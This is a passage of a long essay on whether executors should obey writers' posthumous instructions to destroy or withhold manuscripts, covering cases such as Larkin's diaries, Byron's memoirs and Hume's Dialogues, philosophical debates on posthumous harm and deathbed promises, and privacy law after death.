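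Carlotta said that O'Neill had wanted the delay only for the sake of his elder son, who had since died. But in 1951, after the son's death, O'Neill had written to Cerf repeating the twenty-five years and adding that nobody should ever stage the play. The letter undermines what would otherwise have been a good argument from the instruction's purpose. Jonathan and Smolev (2017), in *Dead Hand Control and Estate Tax Considerations*, note the play's reputation as his finest work. Carlotta does not deserve credit for saving it, however, because readers would have had it in 1978 anyway. She gave them the text twenty-two years earlier, and allowed productions that O'Neill had forbidden altogether.

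### Obedience

The poet and Hull University librarian Philip Larkin died in December 1985 and left thirty volumes of diaries. According to Warren's *Notes*, written for a film with Larkin's executor and biographer Andrew Motion, Larkin had made his companion Monica Jones promise to have them destroyed. His secretary, Betty Mackereth, shredded the diaries sheet by sheet and sent the remains to the university incinerator, according to Archives Hub's *Papers of Betty Mackereth relating to Philip Larkin*.

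In *I was Philip Larkin's (third) bit on the side* (Levin, 2010), Mackereth said she had been perfectly happy to destroy the diaries "because that is what he wanted", and had not considered what anyone else might think. She had been half tempted to find out what he really thought of her, but decided it was none of her business. She told Levin she had not looked, but in Motion's version she could not help catching glimpses as the pages went through, and what she saw was "very unhappy, desperate really".

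Mackereth did not weigh the diaries' literary value, and Larkin may have chosen well for that reason, since judging them would have required reading them. Their destruction also benefited other people. Alan Bennett, reviewing Motion's biography in the London Review of Books in 1993, was glad the diaries were gone for the sake of Maeve Brennan, another of Larkin's lovers. She had learned only after his death about his pornography and his affair with Mackereth.

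The fantasy novelist Terry Pratchett, who died in 2015, ordered that a steamroller crush the hard drive containing his unfinished work. Rob Wilkins, his former assistant and the manager of his estate, had it crushed at a steam fair in Dorset in 2017. The remains then went on display at the Salisbury Museum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Must an author's wishes be honored after death?*. Pratchett chose the method as a joke, but he meant the instruction seriously and Wilkins treated it that way. Because Wilkins did it in public, readers could see that he had obeyed, although they could not tell from this whether anyone had kept a copy.

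### Unclear instructions

Larkin's wishes about his other papers were much harder to follow. The Spectator (1986) reported that under one clause of his will, all unpublished writings "should be destroyed unread". Another clause left the decision to his executors. In July 1986 the estate's solicitor told the magazine that he would carry out the rest of the instructions "at a leisurely pace". Its columnist welcomed the delay because it gave time for pressure to build. One of the literary executors, Anthony Thwaite, had already proposed a *Collected Poems* and a *Selected Letters* on January 19, seven weeks after Larkin's death, according to the catalogue entry for Hull History Centre's *Letter. Anthony Thwaite to Monica Jones*.

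The executors kept the papers after a barrister advised them that the will contradicted itself. Larkin's workbooks and unpublished novels are now at Hull, according to Archives Hub's *Papers of Philip Arthur Larkin*. Motion thinks that Larkin was ambivalent and "wanted to be let off the decision". Ian Hamilton raised a similar possibility in the London Review of Books in 1988, when he asked why Larkin had not destroyed the papers himself if he wanted them gone. The contradictory clauses make Motion's reading plausible for most of the papers, but it does not fit the diaries, because Larkin had obtained a separate promise about those.

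Publication did Larkin little good. According to *Philip Larkin's Textual Identities* (Underwood, 2015), some critics found the 83 unpublished poems added in the 1988 *Collected Poems* underwhelming, the letters published in 1992 shocked readers with their racism and misogyny, and Motion's biography made matters worse a year later. Burning everything would not have prevented most of this, because the clause covered papers "in my possession at the date of my death" (quoted in The Independent's *The Agreeable World of Wallace Arnold*), and Larkin had already posted the letters. To keep them out of print, the executors would have had to use their control of the copyright.

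The playwright Edward Albee, who died in 2016, told his executors to destroy any incomplete manuscripts, along with all copies. He did not specify which works were incomplete. A New York theatre had twice scheduled his play *Laying an Egg*, and both times he withdrew it, saying it was not ready. An executor could reasonably rely on Albee's judgment and call the play incomplete, or decide that it was complete enough to rehearse.

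Albee also told his executors, an accountant and a designer, to keep the material strictly confidential and not to let scholars see it. Jonathan and Smolev point out that courts do not usually check whether executors have followed each clause unless someone objects, and Albee left no close relatives who might. In 2017 the journalist Ephrat Livni reported that the estate had followed his instructions to auction his art collection but had not said what it had done with the play. We would expect this silence whether the executors had obeyed him fully or still had the manuscripts.

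### Destruction against the author's wishes

Lord Byron gave his memoirs to his friend Thomas Moore in 1819. He did not want them published while he was alive, but told Moore he could do as he pleased with them afterwards. With Byron's approval, Moore sold them to the publisher John Murray for 2,000 guineas. Byron died in Greece in April 1824. On May 17, three days after the news reached London, a group of men met at Murray's house and burned the manuscript in the fireplace. Murray and Byron's executor, John Cam Hobhouse, had not read it, but both wanted it destroyed, as did the men representing Byron's widow and half-sister. Moore objected that somebody should at least read it first.

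Hobhouse wanted to protect his friend's reputation, and he said Byron had told him in 1822 that he regretted giving the memoirs away. His defence is uncomfortably close to Brod's. Both men cited a private conversation, trusted their own judgment of their friend's real interests over his instructions, and acted out of devotion. If a loyal friend may override an author's wishes whenever he expects a better result, Hobhouse was as free to burn the memoirs as Brod was to save *The Trial*. Brod's judgment is more credible because he had read the novel he was saving. He also left other people the chance to correct him, while burning the memoirs was irreversible.

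### How Hume replaced his executor

In January 1776 the philosopher David Hume, who was seriously ill, made a will leaving his manuscripts to his friend, the economist Adam Smith. Smith was to publish the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, a sceptical work that Hume had held back for years on his friends' advice. Smith would receive £200 once it was published.

Econlib's *The Death of Hume*, a chapter of John Rae's biography of Smith, explains that Smith did not want the job because he was against anyone publishing the *Dialogues*. He also feared a public outcry and thought it might lose him a Crown appointment. He told Hume so when they met at an inn that spring. On May 3 Hume sent him two letters. One, which Smith could show to other people, let him decide when to publish the book, "or whether you will publish it at all". In the other, which was private, Hume told him that his scruples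 were groundless. Hume pointed out that David Mallet had published Lord Bolingbroke's irreligious works after Bolingbroke's death and the king had still given Mallet a post. He added that if Smith decided never to publish, he should leave the papers sealed with Hume's family.

Hume had released Smith, but he still wanted the book published. On June 8 he asked his printer, William Strahan, to publish it if he died, and to say nothing about the request. Strahan agreed, and four days later Hume added a codicil (an amendment to a will) that gave Strahan all the manuscripts. In another codicil, on August 7, Hume asked him to publish within two years. If the *Dialogues* had not appeared after two and a half years, they would pass to Hume's nephew David, who would have a duty to publish them as "the last request of his uncle".

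Hume also had extra copies made. On August 15 he offered one to Smith, writing that it would "bind you to nothing, but will serve as a security". Smith promised to preserve it but objected to the deadline, which he thought would give Strahan an honourable excuse to delay. Hume replied that he trusted Strahan completely and had included the clause in case Strahan died. Hume died two days later, on August 25. Strahan eventually declined to publish the book, so Hume's nephew published it in 1779.

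Smith later told Strahan that if Hume had left the decision to him, he would have preserved the manuscript carefully, but "it never should have been published in my lifetime". Smith lived until 1790. Because he spoke up while Hume could still respond, Hume was able to choose someone else and got the result he wanted. Smith also turned down the £200 because Hume had meant it as payment for a task Smith had declined, although Hume's brother insisted that the money was legally Smith's. Smith's fears about the book proved exaggerated. The *Dialogues* caused little stir in Britain, and he received far more abuse for a letter he published describing how cheerfully Hume had faced death.

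Brod had warned Kafka too, but making extra copies, as Hume did, would not have helped Kafka, who wanted his manuscripts destroyed. Extra copies help a principal who wants a book published, because only one holder has to be willing to publish it. They make destruction less likely, because every holder has to obey.

Smith generally took Hume's instructions seriously. When Strahan proposed publishing some of Hume's letters, Smith told him that the main consideration was "the will of the Dead", and that Hume had always wanted his papers burned, apart from the *Dialogues* and a short autobiography. This was consistent with Smith's earlier refusal to publish the *Dialogues*, because Hume had released him from that instruction but had never released anyone from burning the other papers. But Smith also disliked the idea of publishing the letters, so he could respect Hume's wishes without acting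 against his own.

### What the deciders stood to gain

Most of the people who made these decisions had something at stake themselves.

| Work | Instruction | Decision | The decider's own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aeneid* | Burn or hold back; accounts differ | Varius published | The emperor's favour |
| *The Original of Laura* | Destroy if unfinished | Son published | Income as heir |
| *Until August* | Destroy | Sons published | Income as heirs |
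| *Confessions of the Flesh* | No posthumous publication | Heirs published | Income from the rights |
| *Long Day's Journey into Night* | Wait 25 years; never stage | Widow published and allowed productions; Cerf refused | Widow gained income from productions; Cerf lost a successful book |
| Larkin's diaries | Destroy | Mackereth shredded them | Her affair with him stayed secret |
| Larkin's other papers | Destroy, or let executors decide | Executors kept and published them | Thwaite edited the books; Motion wrote the biography |
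| Pratchett's hard drive | Crush | Wilkins obeyed | The estate gave up possible income |
| Albee's unfinished plays | Destroy and keep confidential | Unknown in 2017 | Estate could lose or keep valuable work |
| Byron's memoirs | Moore free to publish after death | Executor, publisher and family's representatives burned them | Family avoided scandal; Moore repaid Murray |
| Hume's *Dialogues* | Publish | Smith declined beforehand | Avoided an outcry; gave up £200 |

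When an executor benefits from their own reading of an unclear wish, other people have less reason to trust that reading, even if the executor is sincere. Dmitri Nabokov could have wanted both the money and readers for his father's book. Motion may be right that Larkin wanted to be let off the decision, but Motion's biography depended on access to the papers. The Independent's column makes fun of this by inventing a publisher who barely knew Larkin and is eager to print everything, with introductions by himself. When the letters came out, PN Review predicted that the estate would profit for a time and wondered about the longer term.

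Self-interest can also favour obedience. Mackereth had not told anyone about her affair with Larkin, and his diaries could have exposed it. She said she was doing what he wanted, and nothing suggests otherwise, but she would have had a good reason to shred them even if he had asked her not to. An agent's willingness to give something up is better evidence of their motives. Cerf gave up one of the great American plays to honour O'Neill's instruction, and Smith refused money that Hume's family wanted him to take. This shows that profit was not their reason, though it does not show that they were right.

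### What the famous rescues leave out

The cases of Virgil and Kafka show that a condemned manuscript can be a great book, but an executor can't use them to judge how likely that is for their own manuscript, because cases that ended differently are rarely remembered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred executors are each ordered to burn a manuscript. Sixty obey, mostly without telling anyone. Of the forty who refuse, thirty-seven find something dull and leave it in a box, and three publish a masterpiece and are the ones later generations hear about.

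People also simplify the cases they remember. Emily Dickinson's sister Lavinia burned most of Emily's correspondence, as Emily had asked, and then found the poems, about which Emily had left no instructions. The poems became famous, and Lavinia's obedience was largely forgotten. The Paris Review, for example, lists her among the relatives who refused to destroy a writer's work.

The losses from obedience are just as hard to measure. Nobody can now find out whether Larkin's diaries would have made a remarkable book or a monotonous one. Lost works also tend to gain a reputation they may not deserve. Lord John Russell, who had read much of Byron's memoirs, thought that a few pages were too indelicate to print and that the rest showed little of Byron's genius.

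Even when a manuscript survives, publishing it may do little for its author. Ernest Hemingway left a draft of about 200,000 words, which his son Patrick cut by more than half and published as *True at First Light* in 1999. *The executor's song* (Miller, 2018) reports that the book became a bestseller but that most reviews were negative. Joan Didion objected that Hemingway had clearly wanted to be survived only by words he had judged fit to publish. The Spectator Australia quotes Patrick's reply that his father had left the material and "didn't destroy it". Sylvia Plath submitted a story to a magazine in 1952, and the magazine rejected it. It was published as a book decades after her death, and The New World's reviewer found it unspectacular.

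The most admired of the rescued works, the *Aeneid*, *The Trial* and *Long Day's Journey into Night*, were either finished or substantial, and people close to the author knew how good they were before deciding to save them. Several of the disappointing ones were fragments, or drafts that the author had been too ill to finish. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but an executor who has only fragments should expect a work closer in quality to *Laura* than to *The Trial*.

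Some of the harm from disobedience occurs before the author's death, so a list of rescued works doesn't show it. In *The Right To Destroy*, Strahilevitz (2004) argues that when courts stop owners from destroying valuable things, they may discourage people from creating them. Writers who expect an executor to publish everything may be less candid, take fewer risks, write less, or burn their drafts early. Smith told Strahan that when a relative who had corresponded with Hume for years fell ill, Hume feared that the relative's heir would publish his letters, so he got them back and had them burned at once.

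## Whether disobedience can wrong the dead

Hume had his letters burned because he cared what people would read after his death. If the heir had published them instead, Hume would never have known. Some philosophers think publication would still have harmed or wronged him. Others think nothing people do after someone's death can harm or wrong that person, in which case an executor has to consider only the living.

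To harm someone is to make their life go worse for them, while to wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to them. A thief whose theft benefits the victim has still wronged them. A posthumous interest is a stake that a person is said to have in what happens after their death, such as Kafka's interest in having his novels burned.

### The missing subject

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Heathwood's survey of the debate, *Posthumous Harm* (2025), applies the same reasoning to events after death. Harm requires someone whose life goes worse, and a dead person no longer exists, so there is nobody left for those events to harm. The argument assumes that there is no afterlife, which most philosophers on both sides accept for the sake of discussion.

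Ernest Partridge gave a modern version in 1981. According to *The interests of the dead*, he argued that interests require someone to have them, so none remain once that person has died. Joan Callahan rejected posthumous harm in 1987 for much the same reason. James Stacey Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, goes further and argues that nobody can wrong the dead either. Walter Ott reaches a similar conclusion in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, using the case of Mrs White, who spent much of her working life building up a small laundromat. Ott asks to whom her son would owe a duty to keep it going.

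The first premise should require only that the victim exist when things are bad for them, because a cause can operate before its victim exists. Heathwood imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy named Jules will be born two years later. The waste may harm Jules even though he did not exist when the company dumped it. Worded this way, the premise leaves open whether the cause could also come after the victim has died.

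Some opponents of posthumous harm, including Partridge and Callahan, also hold that nothing can harm a person unless it affects their experience. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face, so he never suffers for it. Most people think this is a misfortune for him. The missing-subject argument alone is compatible with that view, since the man is alive, but the experience requirement commits Partridge and Callahan to saying that his friends do him no harm. Partridge accepted this conclusion reluctantly because he could find no principled way to distinguish the deceived man from a dead one.

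Suppose a poet writes a note at thirty asking for his early poems to be burned, forgets about it, and dies at seventy. If the missing-subject argument is sound, ignoring the note cannot harm him, but neither could ignoring a request he had repeated on his last day, because death ends all of a person's wishes, remembered or forgotten.

On Taylor's view, an executor holding a manuscript owes its author nothing and should consider only how burning or keeping it would affect the living. Partridge would give the executor more reason to obey. He thought it wrong to break wills and promises after a death, partly because living people benefit from knowing that others will honor their own wills and the promises made to them.

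### The living person as the victim

In 1984 George Pitcher replied that the victim is the person who was once alive. Hauskeller (2017) explains and criticises this argument in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. Pitcher thought that an event harms people when it goes against their more important desires and interests, whether or not they find out. He gave the example of the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose an inherited condition had made the early death inevitable, and Berkeley had died first. Pitcher held that having a son who was going to die young would still have been a misfortune for Berkeley throughout his time as a father.

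In the 1970s, Joel Feinberg defined harm as the invasion of an interest, and he thought that interests could outlive people and be the true subjects of harm. By 1984 he had rejected the idea that interests themselves are harmed, because it treated them "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". He now agreed with Pitcher that the harm falls on the person as they were when alive, and dated it from when they first had the interest.

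This seems to require an event to cause something in the past. Kafka wrote his pencil note in 1922, and Brod published *The Trial* in 1925. If publication harmed Kafka in 1922, it looks as though Brod changed something three years earlier. Pitcher and Feinberg deny this, and their reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. In 1922 Kafka wanted his novels burned.
2. Whether a wish about the future comes true depends on what happens later.
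3. Brod published in 1925, so the wish that Kafka had in 1922 was one that would fail.
4. It is bad for people to have an important wish that will fail, at the time when they have it.
5. Publication therefore made it true that Kafka was worse off in 1922 than he would have been if Brod had burned the novels.

This account does not require backward causation. Heathwood compares it to the case of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes again in five years, that makes it true that today's cigarette was not her last, but it does not change today's cigarette. Pitcher's own example was that if the world were destroyed under Ronald Reagan's successor, Reagan would already have been the penultimate president while he was in office.

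Callahan objected that a careless undertaker would be to blame before doing anything wrong, since the harm would come before the act. But the philosopher Raymond Belliotti has pointed out that blame can begin with the act even if the harm is earlier. Hauskeller objects that the future is open. He argues that if it was already true in 1922 that Brod would publish, Brod could not have done otherwise. Heathwood replies that someone who believes in an open future can say that Kafka's wish became a failed wish only in 1925. That view may be odd, but it does not involve backward causation.

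Hauskeller also objects that, on Pitcher's account, no life is ever complete. Suppose a philosopher dies and someone soon destroys his masterpiece, someone else finds a copy two hundred years later, and eventually everyone forgets it. His life would seem to get worse, then better, then worse again. Pitcher could answer that the life has only one value, which depends on events both before and after death, and that people are slow to learn it. This is strange, but anyone who thinks that Nagel's deceived man is unlucky already accepts that a person can be wrong about how well their life is going.

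Step 4 is harder to defend. Taylor grants that later events can make earlier descriptions true, but asks why this should amount to harm. Being the penultimate president, for example, was neither good nor bad for Reagan. Pitcher and Feinberg also need the claim that a failed wish is bad for the person who had it, even if that person never learns that it failed. Their account of timing removes one reason to doubt this claim but doesn't support it.

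Other philosophers have proposed that a person's death leaves a subject who can still be harmed. Daniel Sperling proposes an immaterial "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé has suggested that people persist as abstract objects. It is hard to see how such a thing could be worse off, or why harming it would harm the author. The view that the victim is the person as they were when alive requires fewer assumptions, because nobody disputes that Kafka existed in 1922.

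If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, an executor who publishes a manuscript against the author's orders harms the author as he was when he wanted it burned. The same reasoning might apply to the poet who forgot his note, since at thirty he did want his poems burned.

### Boonin and the wish that lapsed

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) defends posthumous harm at book length. According to Timmerman's 2022 review, *David Boonin*, the book opens with the painter Clyfford Still, who spent most of his life trying to keep his art together in one museum or, failing that, locked away from the public forever. He left roughly 2,400 works and got his museum about thirty years after he died. Boonin thinks getting the museum was good for Still, and that selling the works separately around the world would have harmed him.

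Boonin starts with a case about living people. Carol has agreed to be faithful to Bob but secretly has an affair that never affects his experience. Boonin compares Bob's life with that of Rob, whose life is identical except that nobody cheats on him, and expects most readers to agree that Rob's goes better. He argues that the best explanation is that Carol frustrated Bob's desire for a faithful partner. People also have desires about what happens after they die, and others can frustrate those desires. If frustrating a desire is enough to harm someone, then acts after a death can harm the person who died. Boonin adds that people have a moral reason not to cause such harm.

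Boonin answers the worry about backward causation by returning to Carol. She harms Bob the moment she cheats, however far away he is, although no physical cause can act instantly across a distance. He argues that this kind of harm need not follow the rules of physical causation. Timmerman finds no fault with the comparison but wonders whether it counts against the idea that frustrated desires harm people. Timmerman also thinks the book will mainly persuade readers who already share its starting intuitions. An executor who thinks Carol did Bob no harm can reject the argument at its first step.

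Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, notes another possible explanation of what happened to Bob, which is that honest relationships might be part of a good life whether or not a person wants them. Events after death might harm people on that theory too, so Boonin's conclusion could hold without his explanation.

The explanation matters to an executor who claims that publication did the author good. If people benefit only from getting what they want, posthumous fame benefits only authors who wanted it, and Brod cannot claim to have done Kafka a favour simply by making him famous. He might be able to claim this if some things are good for people regardless of what they want. But the philosopher Peter Railton called a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage them even when they were rational and aware. An executor who could count benefits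 that the author would have rejected could also justify overriding almost any instruction.

The poet's forgotten note raises the hardest problem for theories based on desire. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when the boy turned fifty. If the son has lost interest by then, missing the ride seems to be no loss to him. But death also leaves us with only past desires, as an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observed.

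Boonin answers that people have some desires only on condition that the desire lasts. Someone who wants to go for a walk later usually wants to go only if they still feel like it when the time comes. Nobody wants cremation only on condition that they still want it when they are dead. Boonin can therefore ignore the boy's lapsed wish and still count the dead person's. Heathwood objects that the boy might have wanted the ride at fifty even if he no longer wanted it by then, and skipping it would still seem harmless. Another answer is that a wish stops counting when the person changes their mind, which the dead have not done. But the boy's wish would be just as easy to ignore if he had lost it through a blow to the head rather than by changing his mind.

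Forgetting is different from all of these. The poet may have stopped thinking about his note because he considered the matter settled, in which case he still wanted the poems burned, just as people still want many things they aren't thinking about. Or he may have stopped caring, so that he would have shrugged if someone had shown him the note the day before he died. Burning the poems would then satisfy a wish he no longer had when he died. An executor who accepts Boonin's argument should try to find out which is more likely, for instance by checking whether the poet later reprinted the poems or read them in public.

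An example of Derek Parfit's raises another difficulty. A patient either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow, and he will remember neither. It seems reasonable for him to hope for the ten hours yesterday. If past harms matter so little, harms to the dead may not matter either, since Pitcher's and Boonin's accounts place them all in the past. But this attitude is easier to understand in the patient than in someone else. A daughter reading about her late mother's surgery would surely wish that it had lasted one hour and not ten. An executor is in the daughter's position, except that he can still affect whether the dead person's wishes are carried out.

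### Wrongs that need no harm

Hauskeller thinks that people can wrong the dead without harming them. He compares harming people to kicking them, which requires them to be present, and wronging them to remembering them, which can happen long after they have gone. If his wife had an affair that he never discovered, he says, she would wrong him but not harm him. An executor who broke his word to an author would likewise wrong the author without making the author's life go any worse.

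This avoids disputes about what makes a life go well, but it leaves open Ott's question of who is owed the duty. Following Pitcher, one can again reply that the executor owes it to the person as they were in life, when he gave them his word. This reply is arguably more convincing for wrongs than for harms, because a promise has a definite recipient when it is made.

Breaking a promise is only one way to wrong the dead. A friend who accepts a key to the author's desk, knowing what the author wants and intending to do the opposite, betrays the author's trust even if he never says "I promise". Someone who finds a diary marked "unread" and reads it for amusement shows disrespect, even if they never dealt with its author. These wrongs don't always occur together. An executor who promised to burn a diary but locks it away unread has broken the promise, but has shown the author more respect than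 one who publishes extracts.

Disrespect may not depend on what the dead person cared about. Geoffrey Scarre, in *Speaking of the Dead*, imagines a Dr Smith who waits until Professor Jones has died to falsely accuse him of academic misconduct. Scarre accepts that the lie does not harm Jones in the ordinary way if Jones never cared what people would think of him after his death. But he gives some weight to Immanuel Kant's view that such a lie still wrongs the dead person, because every moral agent has a status that others should respect. Kant believed that a person who slandered him a hundred years in the future would injure him "right now", though he admitted that he could not explain how.

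Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, is unpersuaded by such cases. He asks readers to imagine a lie about a dead person that affects no living friend or relative, reveals no bad character in the liar, and is of a kind that would otherwise be permissible. He thinks nothing about such a lie would be wrong. He may be right about a harmless story about a stranger, but the test works less well for promises. Suppose Monica Jones had kept Larkin's diaries in a cupboard where nobody would ever find them. Nobody alive would have been worse off, and she might have acted out of love, but she would still have failed to do what she had told him she would.

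The dispute also depends on what a right is. Smolensky's *Rights of the Dead* (2009) contrasts the will theory with the interest theory. On the will theory, only someone who can make choices can hold a right, which excludes the dead and people in a coma. On the interest theory, anyone with interests that the law protects can hold one. Smolensky prefers the interest theory, partly because judges speak of the rights of unconscious patients. This shows that a right-holder need not be able to choose, but an unconscious patient is still alive, so the comparison cannot settle whether a dead person has any interests to protect.

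### Promises that nobody can release

The person who received a promise can release the agent from it, as Hume released Smith from publishing the *Dialogues*, but after that person dies, nobody can. One might conclude that the promise then binds forever, or that it no longer binds because nobody is left to hold the agent to it.

Some theories hold that breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it, appealing either to that person's rights or to the harm that breaking the promise could do them. *Directed Obligations and the Trouble with Deathbed Promises* (2015) argues that neither kind of theory, in its current form, can explain a duty to keep a promise that falls due after the person dies. In *Promises to the Dead*, Taylor (2021) considers people who find meaning in projects that will produce results only after their death, and who ask others to promise to look after those projects.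 He argues that none of the main theories of promising explains why a promise to someone now dead would bind. By contrast, Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, argues that a promise can bind a person directly to someone who cannot acknowledge it.

When someone makes a deathbed promise, both people expect the one who receives it to be dead when it has to be kept. If death cancelled the promise, it would have been worthless from the start. The dying person relied on it, perhaps by not burning their papers while they still could. The agent accepted that trust knowing that the person would die first, so the death cannot be an excuse for breaking the promise. This is a good reason to think that the promise binds, even if philosophers have not agreed on a theory that explains why.

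The agent may still be justified in breaking the promise. Lam compares deathbed promises to a promise to buy a child candy, which a parent need not keep if there are serious moral objections to getting the only candy left. A philosopher answering a question on AskPhilosophers agrees that other duties can outweigh a promise and that promises contain unspoken qualifications, but adds that the death of the person who received the promise should not change these calculations. If an agent would have had to keep the promise while the author was alive and refusing to give way, the agent should normally keep it now.

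A principal's power to release an agent from a promise does not pass to the agent when the principal dies. The agent therefore cannot release himself on the grounds that the principal would have done so if asked, even when there is good evidence for this, such as a history of granting similar requests. He can conclude that the promise never covered the situation, or that something more important justifies breaking it. If he breaks it, he should say so openly.

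Someone who never promised to follow the instructions cannot break a promise by disobeying, but could still harm the dead person, if Boonin is right, or treat them with disrespect. This applies to Brod, who had refused to burn Kafka's papers, and to the sister who found a note in her brother's desk and had agreed to nothing. Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, notes that some people recognise broader duties to the dead, such as protecting their interests or helping to achieve ends they valued.

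Such duties would be weaker than a promise in one respect. A person who has not agreed to burn the papers can reasonably leave them for their current owner to deal with. But not having agreed does not entitle her to publish them, just as Brod's refusal did not entitle him to. An executor who takes the job knowing about the instruction is closer to someone who promised, because he could have declined the job, as Smith did.

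### How much the claims of the dead weigh

Even if the dead have claims, the living may have stronger ones. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that sick people have a right to organs from those who have just died, even those who had clearly refused. Scarre replies that the conflict is between a patient's interest in staying alive and the interest the dead person had, while alive, in controlling his own body, so it is not really between the living and the dead. The patient's interest might still be stronger, but not merely because the other person is dead.

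Fabre's argument would be of limited use to an executor even if it were right, because withholding a novel doesn't put anyone's life at risk, as withholding a kidney can. Readers do have a real interest in a great book, and there may be millions of them, but most will lose little if they never know it existed.

Boonin suggests comparing such claims by the strength of the desires behind them. Chan would have liked more guidance, and mentions the overflowing Paris cemeteries of the late 1700s. The authorities moved the remains into the Catacombs, which helped the living, but the dead would probably have objected to becoming a tourist attraction. An executor would also find it hard to measure how strong a desire was. Kafka's detailed lists suggest that he felt strongly, but someone who wrote a single line might have felt just as strongly.

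The interests of living people can favour either keeping or destroying the papers. Relatives may want the income from a book or may dread what it says about them. People whose secrets are in a diary can suffer if it is published, so their interests often support the author's wish to have it burned. The law also protects some of them. But if a diary contains evidence that would clear an innocent prisoner, the prisoner's claim is far stronger than the author's wish for privacy. That would justify keeping the relevant pages and showing them to a lawyer, but not publishing the rest.

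Lam doubts that a dead person's wishes matter morally. He imagines an author who spends his life on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia and, as he dies, asks for his book to be published. His survivors know the book is dangerous but publish it out of respect, and hundreds of people die after relying on it. Lam argues that if people can wrong an author by letting his work come to nothing, they can also wrong him by letting it do harm. He concludes that the living should do whatever is best for the living, and that the fact that someone wanted something done gives them no moral reason to do it.

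The example supports a weaker conclusion. Avoiding hundreds of deaths matters more than publishing one man's book, but a reason can exist and still be outweighed. If an author asks for a dull manuscript to be burned and nobody else much cares what happens to it, his wish could reasonably settle the matter. On Lam's view, the executor would have no more reason to burn it than to keep it.

### Whether time weakens a wish

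People usually worry less about those who died long ago. Scarre thinks that spreading a scandalous story about Princess Diana would be no worse than spreading one about Cleopatra, apart from the distress it might cause to people now alive. If the victim is the person who was once alive, it makes no difference how long ago she died. He quotes a fictional archaeologist who says that a gentleman who has kept his grave goods for a couple of thousand years "ought to be satisfied", and he thinks this attitude is mistaken.

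But Scarre allows that a wish may be limited in time. Few people care what strangers will think of them in five hundred years, and someone who wanted privacy only while his children were alive has no objection once they have died. O'Neill set such a limit when he asked Random House to wait twenty-five years.

Some reasons for secrecy also weaken over time, because the people named in a diary die, and so do the relatives it would embarrass. An executor who opens a box after eighty years can cite these deaths, but should not simply say that the author matters less than he used to. If the author wanted his novel burned because he thought it was bad, as Kafka did, the passage of time doesn't remove his reason.

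In his lectures on jurisprudence, which Lam quotes, Adam Smith said it was hard to find "at what period we are to put an end to the power" of the dying over their goods. Lam worries that if each generation may tie up property forever, later generations will control less and less wealth. This is a strong reason to limit perpetual trusts, but it has less force against an order to burn a notebook, which an executor can carry out in an afternoon.

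### One's own work and other people's lives

Some instructions burden the living much more. Lam mentions bequests that require grandchildren to marry within a religious faith, or a widow to smoke at least five cigarettes a day. In *The Wishes of the Dead*, a teaching case from the National High School Ethics Bowl, Zaina promises her dying wife Yvonne never to remarry. She also makes promises about coffee and about a trust that can fund only caffeine research. Ten years later she has kept every promise and wonders whether she must keep doing so.

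Yvonne's wish that Zaina not remarry may have been as strong as Kafka's wish that his novels be burned, but it has a weaker claim to obedience. Kafka could have burned his own manuscripts without asking anyone, whereas Yvonne would have had no authority over whom Zaina married if they had divorced, and dying did not give her any. Zaina's promise gives her a reason to stay single, but a new marriage could outweigh it, because staying single would mean giving up a large part of her own life. She would give up very little by keeping her promise about coffee, so she has much less excuse for breaking it. The trust is harder to justify because it keeps money from people who might need it.

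Boonin limits posthumous harm to desires that are relevant to the person's own life, partly to deal with another of Parfit's examples, in which a man hopes that a sick stranger he met once will recover. The recovery seems too remote to benefit the man. This limit does not exclude Yvonne's wish, because Zaina's marriage was a large part of Yvonne's life too. The better objection is that Zaina has more right than Yvonne to decide how to spend the rest of her own life.

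An instruction about a manuscript can also be an instruction about other people. An author who orders his executor to publish a memoir describing his former wife's illness is asking for control over what strangers know about her. An author who asks a friend to spend ten years editing his notebooks is asking for a large share of the friend's life. An executor could consistently burn an author's novel because the author asked, but refuse to publish the memoir, even if the author requested both in the same letter.

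## Privacy after death

Kafka asked Brod in a single note to burn his novels and his diaries, but the two kinds of writing put an executor in different positions. An author who wants a novel burned usually thinks it is bad, while one who wants a diary burned usually objects to anyone reading it, however good it is. Even one relative reading the diary would bring about what the author feared.

An executor who is unsure about an unfinished novel can lock it away and decide later. Locking up a diary, however, protects its author's privacy only until someone opens the safe, and that person may not know or care what the author wanted. Larkin therefore had good reason to want his diaries shredded rather than stored. Kundera would have published Kafka's novels, but he condemned Brod for publishing the diaries.

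When the victim is alive, American law also treats reading and publishing as separate wrongs. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a summary of the law on civil wrongs, someone who opens another person's private mail or searches their safe can be liable without telling anyone what they found. The intrusion need only be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Liability for publicity requires telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is sure to become public, so repeating a secret to one friend is not enough.

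Letters also contain other people's secrets. Suppose a dead man's papers include letters from a friend about her drinking. If his executor publishes them, she can sue for invasion of her own privacy because she is alive. She would lose if her drinking was a matter of legitimate public concern, and the Restatement leaves it uncertain whether the First Amendment allows damages for true statements at all. Copyright may help her more, because the writer of a letter normally keeps the copyright in its words even though someone else owns the paper. The executor would generally need her permission to publish the letters, but could still read them or show them to a biographer, who could report the facts in different words.

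### Why most privacy claims end at death

Under section 652I of the same Restatement, only a living person can sue over an invasion of their own privacy, except when someone has exploited their name or likeness. If the sister publishes her brother's diary, his estate has no privacy claim against her. Smolensky notes that an executor cannot sue for libel on a dead person's behalf either.

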